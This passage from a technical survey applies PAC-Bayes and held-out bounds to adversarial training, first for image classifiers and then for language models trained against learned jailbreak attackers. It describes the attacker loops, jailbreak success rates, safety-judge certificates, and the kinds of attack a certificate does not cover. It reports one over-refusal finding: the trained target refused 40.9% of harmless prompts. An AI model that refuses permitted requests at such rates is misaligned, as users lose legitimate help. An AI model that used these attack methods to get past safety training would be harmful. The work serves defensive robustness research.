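Under the paper's formula, the rise comes mainly from the gradient noise. If the curvature is at most 38 just after the cut, a fourfold increase in curvature multiplies the term by at most 1.5, while doubling the noise doubles the term. Even after both increases, the term is at most a third of its value before the cut, so it can explain the timing of the rise better than its size.

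The estimates also leave out part of the attack's movement. Xu and Zhang argue that adversarial training increases curvature because the gradient that guides the attack changes with the weights. But they hold the perturbations fixed when they measure the curvature. And for attacks with a per-pixel limit, which the experiments use, the extra term in their derivation is zero unless some entry of the input gradient is exactly zero. The measured rise in curvature is evidence about the loss at the perturbed images, but it does not confirm this explanation.

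The paper also does not report the value of the full bound. Its estimates cover only the 20 directions with the highest curvature. A tenfold reduction in variance adds $\tfrac12\ln10\approx1.15$ to the KL term for each direction. The bound divides the KL term by about 224, so the same reduction in 20 directions adds 0.10, but in a million directions it would add more than 5,000. The analysis is therefore useful for studying training, but not as a certificate.

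### What a certificate could borrow

PAC-Bayes could use expansiveness to replace an attack it cannot cover with one it can. Suppose a theorem bounds the risk when the attacker targets weights $\tilde w$, but the real attacker targets the final centre $\bar w$ of the posterior. With $R(Q;w)$ for the risk of $Q$ under an attack on $w$, the transfer inequality from performative prediction becomes

$$R(Q;\bar w)\;\le\;R(Q;\tilde w)+L_x\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\|J(x;y,\bar w)-J(x;y,\tilde w)\|.$$

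The last term is at most $L_xq_0(J)\|\bar w-\tilde w\|$ if the expansiveness is finite at every scale. None of the stability papers bounds the term this way.

The result is informative for a small model, such as a linear classifier with 785 weights, expansiveness 0.1, $L_x=1$ and posterior noise of 0.01 per weight. In the running example, an attacker who adds noise twice as wide as the posterior's raises the bound on the gap from 0.158 to 0.177. The attacker's noisy weights are about 0.56 from the centre, which adds 0.056 to the bound. The total of 0.233 holds for an attack on the exact centre, for which the KL term alone was infinite.

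This approach fails for a network with 4.8 million weights. Even with the smooth attack's expansiveness limit of 1.1, keeping the extra term below 0.05 would require noise of about 0.00002 per weight, and the attacker's KL term would then be about 600 million.

The attack may typically move far less than this worst-case limit, and a trainer can measure how far it moves. Let $\tilde w$ be an earlier copy of the model trained on separate data, as in the certificates of Viallard and colleagues for attacks on the prior. The average distance between an image's perturbations against the current model and against $\tilde w$ can be small even where the total variation term in their inequality is 1.

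The trainer must measure movement on fresh images, because $\bar w$ was trained on the certifying sample. Unlabelled images are enough if the trainer runs both attacks on each image for every possible label and records the largest distance. If the images had labels, an ordinary held-out test would be simpler. With a million CIFAR-10-sized images, the allowance for sampling error at 95% confidence is only $0.0043L_x$, but with ten classes and 20 PGD steps per attack, the measurement takes 400 million gradient computations.

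Stability can also supply the missing condition in the earlier PAC-Bayes bound for attacks that depend on the sample. That bound needed a limit, of about $1/m$, on how much replacing one training image changes the attacked loss. For an attack on $\bar w$, the change is at most $L_xq_0(J)$ times the movement of $\bar w$. If the loss is strongly convex with constant $\mu$ and the expansiveness of the training attack is below $\mu/(2G_x)$, Tian and Mao show that the weights move by at most

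$$\frac{4L_w}{m\,(\mu-2q_c(\pi)G_x)}$$

on average, however long training lasts. Their algorithm draws examples at random, but for gradient descent on the whole sample the same recursion holds in every run.

With expansiveness 0.1 and the other constants equal to 1, the weights move by at most $5/m$ and the attacked loss changes by at most $0.5/m$. The square-root term in the earlier bound then doubles. In the running example, this gives a gap of about 0.32 for an attack on the centre of a posterior trained on all 50,000 images. This analysis covers regularized linear models with smooth attacks. For a neural network, the non-convex recursion with the same constants exceeds the $1/m$ limit after two training steps.

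## Guarantees for adversarially trained language models

Developers of language models also use adversarial training loops. An attacker model writes prompts meant to draw harmful responses from a target model, and both models learn from the results. As with images, the attack depends on a model trained on the same data, but several fixes that work for images are harder to apply to text.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment*, describe one such loop. Their training data are 42,537 prompts, each with a preferred response and a more harmful one. The attacker and the target start as copies of the same model, which in the main experiments has 7 billion weights. Each of 30 rounds goes as follows:

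1. Draw 1,024 prompts from the training data.
2. Have the attacker rewrite each prompt in 8 ways.
3. Score each version by how strongly the current target favours the harmful response over the preferred one, with an adjustment for how the original model behaves.
4. Train the attacker to write more like the highest-scoring version and less like the lowest-scoring one.
5. Train the target to favour the preferred response when it receives the highest-scoring version.

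On an outside benchmark, the success rate of plain harmful requests fell from 56.3% to 11.3%, and that of the strongest attack tested fell from 67.5% to 41.3%. When the attacker stayed fixed throughout training, the final rates were 31.3% and 55.0% respectively, so updating the attacker helped. The target also became overcautious, refusing 40.9% of a set of harmless prompts, up from 20%.

### Sample, prior and attacker

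The table matches this loop to the parts of the PAC-Bayes theorem.

| Part of the theorem | In this loop | Does its condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The prompts and their paired responses | Yes, if they are independent draws from one population |
| Hypothesis | The target's weights | There is no condition |
| Prior | A distribution centred on the starting model | Yes, if that model never trained on these prompts |
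| Perturbation kernel | The attacker, with the rule for choosing among its 8 versions | Only in the first round |

*CHASE* (2026), a similar system, defines its attacker as a function that takes only the original prompt and returns an adversarial one. With fixed weights, such an attacker is a perturbation kernel that depends on the example alone. But from the second round on, the attacker's weights depend on other prompts in the sample, which the standard theorem does not allow. Choosing the most effective of the 8 versions is harmless for the same reason that running PGD against the scored network is.

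If one set of weights served as both attacker and defender, the attacker would be part of the hypothesis, and the theorem would apply without an extra KL term. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues against sharing weights because it can make the attacks weaker and less varied, or even lead the attacker to refuse to write them. That work trains two separate models, which seems better for robustness but brings back the dependence.

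Over 30 rounds, the loop of Wang and colleagues uses 30,720 prompts, fewer than the training set contains. A trainer could therefore also avoid the problem by using no prompt twice and applying a one-pass bound. If each round instead draws at random from the full set, about 8,700 of the 30,720 prompts will be repeats.

### Why text is harder than images

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker to changes too small for people to notice. This is hard to do for prompts because any change to a prompt is noticeable, as Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) point out in *Mission Impossible*. They propose splitting a prompt into a concept, such as the topic of a request, and a query, the wording around it. The attacker may change only the query. This is sensible, but a worst-case loss also needs a precise test of whether two prompts share a concept, and people may disagree about that.

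Without such a limit, the worst-case loss is useless, because the attacker may replace every prompt with the same text, and a single text that draws out a harmful response makes the loss 1 on every example. Even with a limit on length, there are far too many texts to compute the maximum by checking each one. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) gives about $10^{90}$ strings of 20 tokens.

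The number of strings matters less if the attacker must use the same one for every prompt. Fitting one 20-token string to the whole sample adds at most $20\ln 32{,}000\approx207$ to the KL term. If nothing else contributes to the KL term, the bound on the generalization gap is about 0.05 with 42,537 prompts but vacuous with 100. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes the same difficulty in optimizing prompts for ordinary tasks, and uses more informative priors to get useful bounds from small samples.

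Unlike PGD, a learned attacker has its own weights. If those weights were trained on the sample used to compute the bound, rerunning the attacker against the final target does not remove the attack's dependence on that sample. The trainer could instead fix a procedure that trains a new attacker against each target being scored, using only prompts outside the sample. The standard theorem would then apply, because the attack would depend only on the target, the example and separate data. This would take a lot of compute for a Gaussian posterior, since every network drawn would need its own attacker, but a bound for a single model needs only one.

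The attacker's prompts are also not draws from a fixed population. Over 30 rounds, the attacker in this loop writes 245,760 prompts, but they derive from at most 30,720 originals, and a bound can count only the originals. If an attacker instead writes prompts without starting from an original, everything it would write once its weights are frozen forms a population, and the trainer can draw as many independent examples from it as they can label.

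### Bounds for language models so far

Published PAC-Bayes bounds for language models mostly rely on compression. The prior assigns probability about $2^{-L}$ to a model that a computer can reconstruct from $L$ bits, so the KL term is about $0.69L$. The posterior puts all its probability on one model, so the guarantee applies to a model that people can deploy without drawing weights at random.

The first such bounds for language models treated whole documents as independent examples. They were informative only for heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, an early language model, that wrote ungrammatical text. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) used a martingale argument to treat each token as a data point instead. On a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, it bounded the error in predicting the next token at 47.5%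 for a LLaMA2 model with 7 billion weights and 58.3% for one with 70 billion, compared with almost 100% for random guessing. The larger model has the weaker bound because its compressed encoding is longer. These bounds cover only new continuations of text already in the corpus. The corpus is fixed, and no attacker chooses any of it.

Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, limit how much a model can learn from its data in post-training, the stage after pretraining. Their algorithm proposes a small change to the weights, tests the changed model on the whole dataset, and learns only whether it did better than the best model so far. After $b$ such comparisons, at most $2^b$ final models are possible, however many weights the algorithm changed. For a loss between 0 and 1 and $m$ independent examples, a union bound gives

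$$|R_D-R_S|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{b\ln2+\ln\frac2\delta}{2m}}.$$

With the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, 150 comparisons guarantee a gap of at most 0.085 with 95% confidence. Those comparisons were enough to raise the test accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 80.0% to 82.9%, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without instruction training improved only from 55.0% to 55.2%.

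The dataset in these experiments was fixed in advance, but the counting argument could also cover an attacker. If the attacker and the target learned only from 150 yes-or-no comparisons in total, there would be at most $2^{150}$ possible pairs of models. With 42,537 prompts, the gap would be at most 0.036, even if the attacker learned from the certifying sample. Whether an attacker could become dangerous from so little feedback is an open question.

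Labiad and colleagues also prove a bound for an adversary who corrupts some of the feedback during training. The chance that corrupting $k$ examples in each comparison changes the final model is at most $b(2k+1)/\sqrt{2\pi m}$. For 150 comparisons on GSM8K, the bound exceeds 1 even when $k=1$, so it provides no guarantee.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) comes closer to what a safety guarantee needs, because it deals with rewards for responses the model itself generates. Its prior measures only the change from the pretrained model, and that change has to be compressed to very few numbers. A similar bound could use the probability of a harmful response as the loss, since for a fixed target, that probability depends only on the prompt.

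### Certifying the judge

The most developed safety application concerns judges, models that label other models' responses as safe or unsafe. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) adapt existing judges of up to 8 billion weights to new safety data by freezing the original weights and training a very small add-on. In the most compressed case, the add-on has one number for each of 32 layers, and its weights and scale take up 80 bits. The frozen weights add nothing to the bound if they were fixed without using the sample.

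The table shows the range of results for five judges with these small add-ons. The bounds hold with 95% confidence and are computed on the same examples used for training.

| Benchmark | Training examples | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

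Ordinary low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the standard way to fine-tune a large model with little compute, gave a vacuous bound in every case. On BeaverTails, its add-ons took at least 800,000 bits, which makes the KL term about 550,000 for 300,567 examples. Their test errors were lower, at 14.0% to 14.6%, so the guarantees for the smaller add-ons came with some loss of accuracy.

These certificates assume that the judge labels responses from a model whose weights, system prompt (standing instructions) and sampling method stay the same, and that the population of prompts does too. The prompts may be attacks, as in Egida, which consists of attempts to get around safety training. But Egida's attacks come from a fixed collection, whereas the attacker in a training loop changes every round. The BeaverTails certificates apply to judging responses from Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, and a different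 model would need a new labelled sample.

Su and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayes bound for pretraining, which assumes that prompts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Their theorem about jailbreaking (using prompts to get around safety training) is separate and makes different assumptions, so it does not extend the PAC-Bayes guarantee to adaptive attacks.

### A certificate for one target and its attackers

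A trainer with the dataset of Wang and colleagues could get a valid guarantee today by reserving some prompts. The procedure would be:

1. Before any training, choose 10,000 of the 42,537 prompts at random and lock them away. Nobody may use them to train the target or the attacker, or to choose settings.
2. Run the adversarial loop on the other 32,537 prompts. This is enough for all 30 rounds without repeats and leaves 1,817 prompts for tuning.
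3. Freeze the target, including its system prompt, its sampling settings and any safety filters.
4. Train the attacker further against the frozen target, still using only the 32,537 prompts. Then freeze the attacker, along with the number of versions it writes and the rule for choosing among them.
5. Fix the rule that decides whether a response is harmful.
6. Unlock the reserved prompts. Attack each one, collect one response from the target, and count the harmful responses.

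The held-out bound limits the probability that the frozen target responds harmfully when a new prompt from the same population passes through the frozen attacker. If 300 of the 10,000 responses are harmful, the bound is 3.4% with 95% confidence. It does not require either model to be small or compressible.

Using only the last attacker from the loop could miss important attacks. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) that their attacker's prompts tended to become less varied during training. In *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacker against several targets at once, the attacker moved on to new approaches after the targets learned to resist the old ones. In step 4, the trainer should freeze attackers from several rounds and training runs and, for each prompt, use the most effective version that any of them writes. This makes the test harder without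 loosening the formula.

The choice of judge in step 5 can matter more than the sampling error. If a model does the labelling, 3.4% bounds only how often that model labels a response harmful. The true rate of harm could be higher by as much as the model's error rate. Even if the best BeaverTails certificate, which bounds that error at 16.9%, applied to these responses, the bound on the true rate would be 20.3%. Human labels for a random 2,000 of the responses would be much more informative. If people found 60 of them harmful, the bound on harm as people judge it would be 4.0%.

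Published test results usually do not meet these conditions. Wang and colleagues tested their trained target on 2,312 prompts, and a judge flagged 0.43% of its responses. That result would give a held-out bound of about 0.9%, but the attacker had not rewritten the test prompts, and the reported settings were the ones that did best on 60 prompts from the same test set.

PAC-Bayes could replace the reserved prompts if labelled examples were very scarce. The trainer would adapt the target with an 80-bit add-on, train a new attacker against it using other prompts, and then use that attacker on the sample. With 1,000 examples and 3% harmful responses, the PAC-Bayes bound on the harmful-response rate would be about 14%. Reserving 200 of those examples instead gives a bound of 6.9% at the same error rate, so PAC-Bayes would help only if losing 200 training examples made the target much worse. Similarly,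 Lamb and colleagues found that held-out bounds for judges became tighter than PAC-Bayes bounds on their two smallest benchmarks once about 10% of the data was reserved.

Several kinds of later attack fall outside the certificate:

- **A new attacker.** Someone may train a different attacker against the frozen target, or write better prompts by hand.
- **More attempts.** The certificate covers one response to one chosen version of each prompt. An attacker who keeps trying may succeed more often.
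- **Different requests.** The reserved prompts may not represent other languages, new topics or longer conversations.
- **A changed target.** Further training, a new system prompt or access to new tools creates a system that nobody has tested.

To prepare for new attackers, the trainer can divide the 10,000 reserved prompts into five blocks of 2,000 and use a previously unused block for each new certificate. If each certificate has a failure probability of at most 1%, all five hold together with 95% confidence, and each has a gap of at most 0.034.
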